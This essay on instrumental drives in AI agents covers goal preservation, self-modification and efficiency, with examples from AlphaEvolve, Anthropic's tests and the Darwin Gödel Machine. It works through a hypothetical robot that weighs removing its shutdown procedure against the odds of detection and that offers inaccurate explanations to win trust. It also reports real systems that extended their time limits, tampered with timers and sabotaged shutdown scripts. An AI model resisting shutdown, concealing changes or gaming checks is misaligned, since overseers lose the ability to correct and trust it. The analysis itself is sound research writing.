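One example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and gets a reward for winning. The interface has a bug that lets the agent type a command setting its utility to the maximum, 1, whatever happens, even if it never wins another game.

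Suppose the agent wins half its games, and each game counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. If it continues unchanged, the value is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. After the command, the agent would have no reason to choose good moves, so suppose it would win only 5 per cent of its games. The table leaves out the game in which it types the command.

| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of typing the command | Choice |
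|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Types it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Plays on |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 from every future game. The ignorant agent expects to play equally well after the command, so it sees no difference. Only the realistic agent recognises that the command would make it lose.

An ignorant agent can also change itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock as self-modifying. If the rover's planner assumes that its program will always run as it does now, it may consider only the minutes saved by the rockier route and ignore the risk to the computer.

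Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every policy it later adopts is equally good by its original utility function in the situations it actually meets. Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Hibbard gave an efficiency argument for this, asking "why go to the effort to self-modify for no improvement?" The 2011 result also holds for ignorant agents, but it shows only that some best policy leaves the agent unmodified. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers all best policies, including those that break ties at random.

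Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the result is almost true by definition, because a realistic agent chooses whatever scores highest by its original goal. The result is still useful for showing that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent preserve its goal, since a very capable hedonistic agent would only be better at finding the bug.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program so that it reports false wins. Omohundro similarly distinguished a robot that values winning from one that values the number in its win counter and would simply increase that number.

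### When part of the goal is not worth storing

The agent in Everitt and colleagues' model uses no resources to store its goal. A real utility function takes up memory, and both Omohundro and Bostrom accept that an agent may delete a part of it that it rarely needs. Deletion is worthwhile under the agent's present goal if storing that part would lower expected utility more than losing it would.

Suppose the chess robot's goal includes a long clause on how to count games interrupted by a power cut. Storing the clause for the rest of the robot's life would reduce its utility by 2 units, and the clause has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever affecting a decision. The robot could keep the clause, delete it, or replace it with a summary that uses 0.3 units and prevents 80 per cent of the loss expected from deletion. The table shows the total of storage and expected loss for each option.

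| Loss from a wrong decision | Keep the clause | Summarise it | Delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.32 | **0.1** |
| 500 | 2 | **0.4** | 0.5 |
| 50,000 | **2** | 10.3 | 50 |

The calculation is the same as for memories, but a mistake is harder to correct. Suppose the robot deletes the clause and then learns that power cuts are common. If it had deleted a memory about power cuts, it would now want the memory back. But after deleting the clause, it no longer values what the clause protected, so its new goal gives it no reason to restore the clause. It should therefore be surer of its estimates before deleting part of its goal than before deleting a memory.

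Omohundro thought this exception was unlikely to matter much, and he is probably right about storage, because memory is cheap. Bostrom also included the resources needed to process the clause, which can be much greater than those needed to store it. If the robot examines a million positions a second and checking the clause adds a microsecond to each, it can examine only half as many. Even then, the robot needn't delete the clause. It can check once after each game whether there was a power cut, and consult the clause only if there was.

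Both writers mention other reasons to change a goal. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might add a desire for revenge to deter attackers. Omohundro suggested that a very poor system might accept payment to take on the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated one might accept a partly changed goal instead of destruction. If the chess robot expects to be destroyed otherwise, spending half its time on draughts serves its present goal better. An agent therefore preserves its goal only when doing so leads to more of what it values now.

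### Parts that serve people

Designers may build parts into an agent that help people supervise it but do nothing for its goal, such as records of what it did, intermediate work that people can read, and a shutdown procedure. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that the agent has a reason to remove such parts. An agent that wants only to make paperclips will not want its shutdown procedure to run, because it would make fewer paperclips if it were shut down.

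The chess robot has different reasons for removing its explanations and its shutdown procedure. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games and uses 3 per cent of its computing to explain its moves in plain English. If its wins are proportional to its computing, dropping the explanations would give it about 30 more wins, which is an ordinary gain in efficiency. The shutdown procedure takes up almost no memory, but the robot has a reason to remove it because people may use it. If there is a 5 per cent chance that they will do so immediately, the procedure reduces the robot's expected wins by 50.

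A system may therefore stop producing readable work even if it does not object to supervision. Arbital adds that optimising a system for one result can change its internal properties even when the system does not explicitly understand how they affect that result. For example, if a program gets higher scores for finishing sooner, optimisation may shorten or remove its explanations without the program deciding to hide anything.

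One reply is that the robot can earn trust by being easy to understand. Suppose that if it stopped explaining itself, there would be a 50 per cent chance of its owners cutting its running time by a fifth. Stopping would then lose it an expected 100 wins, so it should keep explaining. It would no longer have this reason to explain if the chance fell below 15 per cent, perhaps because the owners had stopped reading the explanations. The robot also gains trust from any explanation that convinces its owners, even if the explanation is inaccurate.

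The risk of detection works in a similar way. Suppose the robot's owners will dismantle it at once if they find out that it has removed its shutdown procedure. Keeping the procedure gives the robot an expected 950 wins. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, removing it gives 900, so the robot should keep it. With a 2 per cent chance, removing it gives 980. In this example, the risk of detection deters the robot only if detection is more likely than the shutdown the robot is trying to avoid. Arbital notes that an AI which understands its programmers might try to conceal its modifications.

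A more lasting solution is to include these parts in the agent's own goal. If the robot's utility function counts readable explanations as worth 40 wins, the robot should keep them, because dropping them would add only 30 wins. Producing the explanations is then part of the robot's goal, so its usual reasons for preserving that goal are also reasons to keep them.

A fixed value for explanations can become too small as the robot improves. If better algorithms double its expected wins to 2,000, the computing used for explanations would yield 60 more wins if redirected. The explanations are still worth only 40 wins, so the robot should drop them. A designer could prevent this by making the value of explanations rise with the robot's output.

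The shutdown procedure is harder to value correctly. If the robot values being shut down more than playing on, it will try to get itself shut down. If it values the two equally, it has no reason to resist shutdown or to keep the procedure in working order, so an efficient robot would delete the procedure to save even a few bytes. The robot's goal therefore has to give some value to keeping the procedure working, without giving the robot a reason to make people use it.

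Demski and colleagues warn that a desirable property is unlikely to persist by itself. An agent may keep its records but change the part that makes them accurate. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist changes to its utility function even when its designers specified that function incorrectly, so the mistake can be difficult to fix. If the robot's goal counts pages of explanation, for example, the robot has reason to fill them with whatever takes the least computing and to oppose a change that would require them to be informative.

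## What AI systems have been seen to do

Suppose a coding agent is working through a long list of tasks. It stops to write a program that stores its results, and then finishes the list in half the expected time. The agent has become more efficient, but there are three possible explanations:

- Requested efficiency: its instructions told it to save time.
- Selected efficiency: training rewarded this behaviour, or developers kept this version of the agent because it was faster than others.
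- Chosen efficiency: the agent's goal was to finish the list, and it worked out for itself that storing results would help.

Omohundro predicted that agents would improve themselves without being asked, so only efficiency that a system itself chooses to pursue directly tests his argument. When someone requests efficiency, the results show what improvements the system can find. When a system's makers select for efficiency, the result shows what they value. Such a system can be efficient without ever looking for an improvement, as Omohundro's rationally-shaped systems can.

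### Algorithms for Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to improve computer programs. Engineers give it a starting program and an automatic test that scores any version. The language models receive earlier versions with their scores and propose changes. The system then tests each new version and stores it as a possible starting point for later ones.

One of its tasks was to improve how Google assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle, so the idle processors are stranded. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* gives the rule that the system found. For each machine with room for the job, let *c* be the share of its free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

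−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms do the least harm to the score when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would use up both resources in the same proportion.

For example, suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 8 processors and 10 gigabytes free, which gives a score of about −4.6. The job goes to the first machine, which has the higher score. The second machine would have been left with 6 free processors but only 2 gigabytes of free memory.

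AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google's engineers tested it on recent workloads that the system had not seen, and then used it in all their data centres. They measured an average gain of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. Over one year, that gain equals about two and a half days of the whole fleet's computing, so the break-even rule justifies using up to that much to find it. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been running for more than a year.

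In a second task, AlphaEvolve worked on the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. Training requires multiplying very large matrices, which the chip has to split into smaller blocks. The best block size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that would choose block sizes to minimise the running time on real chips. The engineers gave it half of the matrix shapes they had collected and kept the other half for testing. With the new rule, the multiplication code was 23 per cent faster on average than with the experts' rule.

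Gemini's total training time fell by only 1 per cent, which suggests that this code took up about a twentieth of it, but the saving applies to every training run that uses the code. The search took days, compared with several months of work by specialist engineers.

By 2026 the engineers were applying AlphaEvolve to most of the kinds of efficiency that Omohundro had listed for software. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports these results:

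- In two days, it found better rules for deciding what to remove from a cache, a job that had previously taken people months.
- It reduced the extra data that the Spanner database writes when it reorganises its storage. The ratio of data written to data requested fell by 20 per cent.
- It suggested ways of compiling software that reduced the storage the software needs by nearly 9 per cent.
- It proposed an unusual circuit design that Google built into its next generation of AI chips.

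These are Google's own figures. They show that a system can find worthwhile improvements even in programs that experts have already worked on for years. But in the cases the white paper describes in detail, people chose what to improve, wrote the test and decided whether to use the result. AlphaEvolve also helped speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. This was still requested efficiency, because the engineers had asked for faster code and would have got the same code if AlphaEvolve had run on another company's models.

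### Anthropic's speed test

The AI company Anthropic runs a similar test on each model it releases. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

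Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real AI training, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. It considers comparisons between models, and between models and a person, more informative. The test is good evidence that models have become much better at this task, though the figures come from Anthropic, which makes the models.

The larger speed-up may save little extra time over a whole project. If the code takes up 10 per cent of the project's time, making it 3 times as fast saves 6.7 per cent of the total, and making it 52 times as fast saves 9.8 per cent. An efficient agent that had already made the code 3 times as fast should therefore consider working on the other 90 per cent instead.

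Once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, people couldn't review it fast enough, so an hour of review became more valuable than an hour of writing. Anthropic now also has Claude check every proposed change. The company tested this check on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. This is an example of the resource balance principle, with managers deciding where the extra effort should go.

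In the speed test, the model is told that speed matters, so it doesn't have to notice this itself. Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring that judgement. The company found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion as better in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 per cent for Mythos Preview.

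These moments were chosen because the researcher had gone wrong. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. An agent with this record could often fix a bad plan, but might also abandon a good one for an improvement that wasn't worth making.

### Agents that edit their own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent can change the program, but the model stays fixed.

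Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. The chosen agent studies the record of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The system gives this proposal back to the agent as a task, and the agent edits a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

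After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults to repair, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. Newer models have since scored close to the maximum, so the increase is more interesting than the final score.

In a version of the system where the original agent wrote all the changes, the best result was 39 per cent, so agents that had improved themselves were also better at making further improvements. A version that always built on the highest-scoring agent so far reached 39.7 per cent. The full system's path to its best agent included two changes that lowered the score, which fits the earlier point that an agent can miss good improvements by judging each one separately.

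After rewriting, only about half of the new agents could still edit code. The others did no lasting harm because the archive kept the working versions, and the agents couldn't alter the archive or the rule for choosing among them.

But Zhang and colleagues selected agents for the number of tasks they solved, without counting the resources they used. Some changes probably saved resources. For example, the original agent had to view or replace whole files, while a later version could work with a few lines. Other changes used more resources, such as having the agent try a task several times and another language model pick the best attempt.

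To see whether the change is efficient overall, suppose the original agent uses 1 unit of computing per task and the improved one uses 4, because it makes three attempts and comparing them takes as much computing as one attempt. These computing figures are invented, but the success rates come from the experiment.

| For 100 tasks | Original agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used | 100 units | 400 units |
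| Tasks solved | 20 | 50 |
| Tasks solved per unit | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| Total if a person repairs each failure for 20 units | 1,700 units | 1,400 units |

The improved agent solves fewer tasks for each unit of computing, but it is still the better choice if each unsolved task would use more than 10 units of somebody's time. The increase from 20 to 50 per cent doesn't show whether the system became more efficient, because the benchmark doesn't measure how much time an unsolved task would use.

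The search also takes about two weeks and, in the researchers' words, "incurs significant API costs", or fees for using the language models. Whether it is worth the price depends on how long the improvements last. When the researchers switched to a newer language model, the agent developed on SWE-bench solved 59.5 per cent of tasks and the original agent only 19 per cent, so those improvements carried over to the new model. The improvements developed on Polyglot, a second benchmark, carried over less well. They had raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent with one model, but only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent with the same newer model.

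Later systems give agents more control over how they improve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive and the choice of parents were fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, which can also edit its procedure for modifying itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two others. The Huxley-Gödel Machine considers an agent's descendants as well as the agent, which makes sense if a change is valuable mainly for the later changes it allows. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents improve by sharing their experience.

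Live-SWE-Agent is the closest of these to the efficiency drive, because an agent that builds a tool mid-task gives up time now to save time later. It would count as choosing efficiency only if neither its instructions nor its training had led it to build tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't meet that condition, since its agents are instructed to improve themselves.

### When people select for efficiency

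The essayist Gwern Branwen expects selection to produce efficient agents even if nobody sets out to build them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares "tool AIs", which only give people information, such as which share to buy, with "agent AIs", which also act, for example by buying the share.

Gwern argues on economic grounds that people slow a system down. If waiting for a person's approval takes half the time a trading program needs to act, no improvement to the program can make it more than twice as fast. As the program gets better, its owner gains more by removing the person, and owners who do so will outcompete those who don't.

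He also argues that agents will be better at thinking, because thinking involves choosing what to compute. Some neural networks adjust how long they work on each input, so they can stop early on easy ones and spend the time on hard ones. Others select which examples to learn from. These networks can reach the same accuracy with less computing or data, which gives developers a reason to prefer them.

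Gwern gives a short proof that an agent should perform at least as well as a tool, because it can always refrain from acting and so do whatever the tool does. The proof resembles the earlier one that extra resources can't hurt, and it has a similar weakness. It assumes that the agent has any data and time it needs to learn when not to act. Gwern acknowledges that agents can be harder to build and need much more computing to train. He also lists a reply by Eric Drexler, who expects narrow tools to outcompete agents economically despite agents' advantages.

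The title is a figure of speech. The argument requires only that users and developers keep choosing the systems that give better results for their money, not that a tool wants anything. If Gwern is right, we should expect AI systems to become more efficient whether or not any of them has an efficiency drive.

Developers can also select for efficiency directly. A language model that reasons before it answers produces a reasoning trace that may run to thousands of tokens, and its owner pays for each token. During training, the developer can reward correct answers and subtract a small penalty for every token. The table shows the effect with invented figures. A correct answer earns 1, and the last two columns show the average reward under two penalties.

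| Tokens of reasoning | Correct answers | Penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens | Penalty of 0.04 per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 85% | 0.81 | **0.77** |
| 4,000 | 90% | **0.82** | 0.74 |
| 8,000 | 91% | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Without a penalty on length, training favours reasoning traces of 8,000 tokens. The smaller penalty cuts this to 4,000 and lowers accuracy by one percentage point. The larger one cuts it to 2,000 and lowers accuracy by another five points. The penalty acts as a shadow price, which sets how much accuracy training will give up to save tokens. If the developer sets it higher than the tokens are worth, the model learns to answer after too little reasoning.

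Several research groups trained models with penalties for long reasoning in 2025 and reported much shorter traces with little loss of accuracy. Because training selected for this efficiency, a model may still reason briefly when computing is free and a mistake would do great harm. An agent that had chosen to be brief would think for longer in that situation.

A shorter trace can be easier to read if the model has only stopped repeating itself. But a length penalty, like any reward for finishing sooner, may also remove words that only help a human reader. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported a related effect in a model trained without a length penalty. The model was rewarded mainly for correct answers, and it produced traces that were hard to read and mixed several languages. For its R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. The traces became more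 readable, but the model performed slightly worse.

Developers can therefore keep an AI system's work readable if they are willing to give up some performance. Google didn't have to give up any when it improved its job scheduling. Its engineers used AlphaEvolve instead of training a neural network, partly because AlphaEvolve's rule performed better and partly because they could read and debug it.

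### Changing the limit or the timer

Some systems have run short of time without becoming more efficient. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI tested the AI Scientist, a system that wrote and ran its own machine-learning experiments. When an experiment reached its time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

Extending the time limit instead of speeding up the experiment can be consistent with an efficiency drive, depending on what was scarce for the system. Suppose that extending the limit takes 1 unit of effort and speeding up the experiment takes 20. If the system's goal gives no weight to the computing time it uses, extending the limit is the better choice. The extra time was a cost to Sakana, whose computers ran for longer. The case fits the earlier result that a cap gives an agent a reason to get round it. It also fits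 a simpler explanation, that the system had learned to remove whatever caused an error message.

Systems told to write faster code have also improved the measured speed without making the code faster. For example, they have altered the timer or copied a correct answer that the test had left in the computer's memory. This is very efficient if a system's goal is a high score, but it is worthless to the people who wanted faster code.

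Careful tests can prevent much of this. Google's engineers limited AlphaEvolve to changing the block sizes, so it couldn't speed up the matrix multiplication by getting the answer wrong. When AlphaEvolve rewrote lower-level code for running a language model, they compared the new code's results with the original's on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. That version made the central calculation 32 per cent faster.

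Zhang and colleagues warn that the problem could be worse in a system that edits itself. If the benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as safety, each generation may move further from it. They ran their agents in isolation with strict time limits and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

### Testing for chosen efficiency

Tests of instrumental goals in language models have often looked at behaviour more alarming than seeking efficiency, such as resisting shutdown. In 2025, for example, Palisade Research reported that some of OpenAI's models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they had finished a set of maths problems. The models may have worked out that they couldn't finish if they were shut down. But training that rewards finished tasks could also have taught them to get round obstacles, without any reasoning about shutdown. Tests of efficiency have to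 deal with the same ambiguity.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that even an AI that only makes plans might choose to become more efficient. The best plan uses the owner's money, energy and influence as economically as possible. The AI is itself one of the owner's most useful resources, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry it out and improve itself along the way. The argument leaves out what the owner might lose if the AI made a mistake, and it cannot establish whether real systems reason this way.

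An experiment could test this using the break-even rule. Researchers would give an agent a dull task with an open-ended goal, such as sorting as many records as possible, and a slow program that sorts one record per unit of computing. The agent would be able to see its remaining budget and rewrite the program, but its instructions wouldn't mention speed, saving resources or improving the program. The researchers would enforce the budget from another computer so that the agent couldn't extend it.

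If rewriting the program takes 20 units and makes it 50 per cent faster, the rule predicts a rewrite only when the budget is above 60 units.

| Budget | Records sorted without a rewrite | Records sorted with a rewrite | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 15 | Keep the slow program |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | Keep the slow program |
| 70 | 70 | 75 | Rewrite it |
| 200 | 200 | 270 | Rewrite it |

An agent that has only learned to tidy up code would rewrite the program about equally often at every budget, and an agent with no tendency to improve anything would never rewrite it. An agent that compares the two outcomes should switch at a budget of around 60 units. If the researchers make the rewrite take 40 units instead of 20, the switch should move to about 120.

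The results at 30 and 200 units matter most because the two choices are almost equally good close to 60 units, where even a well-reasoned estimate could lead to either. Thirty runs at each budget should be enough to detect a large difference. If the agent rewrote the program in 6 of 30 runs at the low budget and 24 of 30 at the high one, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

The researchers would also need to show that the agent can make the improvement. In a separate trial, they could ask it directly for a faster program and measure how much computing the rewrite takes and how much it helps. An agent that succeeds there but keeps the slow program with 200 units left has passed up an improvement it could have made. This would show that Omohundro's argument doesn't describe this agent, but it would not refute the argument, which is about agents that maximise expected utility.

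The experiment should include different goals because, if the argument is right, the agent will make the same switch whether it is sorting records or composing tunes. It should also include a goal the agent can easily meet. If the agent has 200 units and needs to sort only 50 records, the slow program is good enough and the agent gains nothing by rewriting it.

Training remains the hardest explanation to rule out, since a language model has seen many examples of programmers storing results to save time. The researchers could test for this by making the habit wasteful. If recomputing a result takes 2 units and storing it until its next use takes 5, an agent that reasons from its goal should delete the result, while one that follows the habit will keep it. They could then reduce storage to 1 unit without pointing out the change and see whether the agent starts to keep its results.
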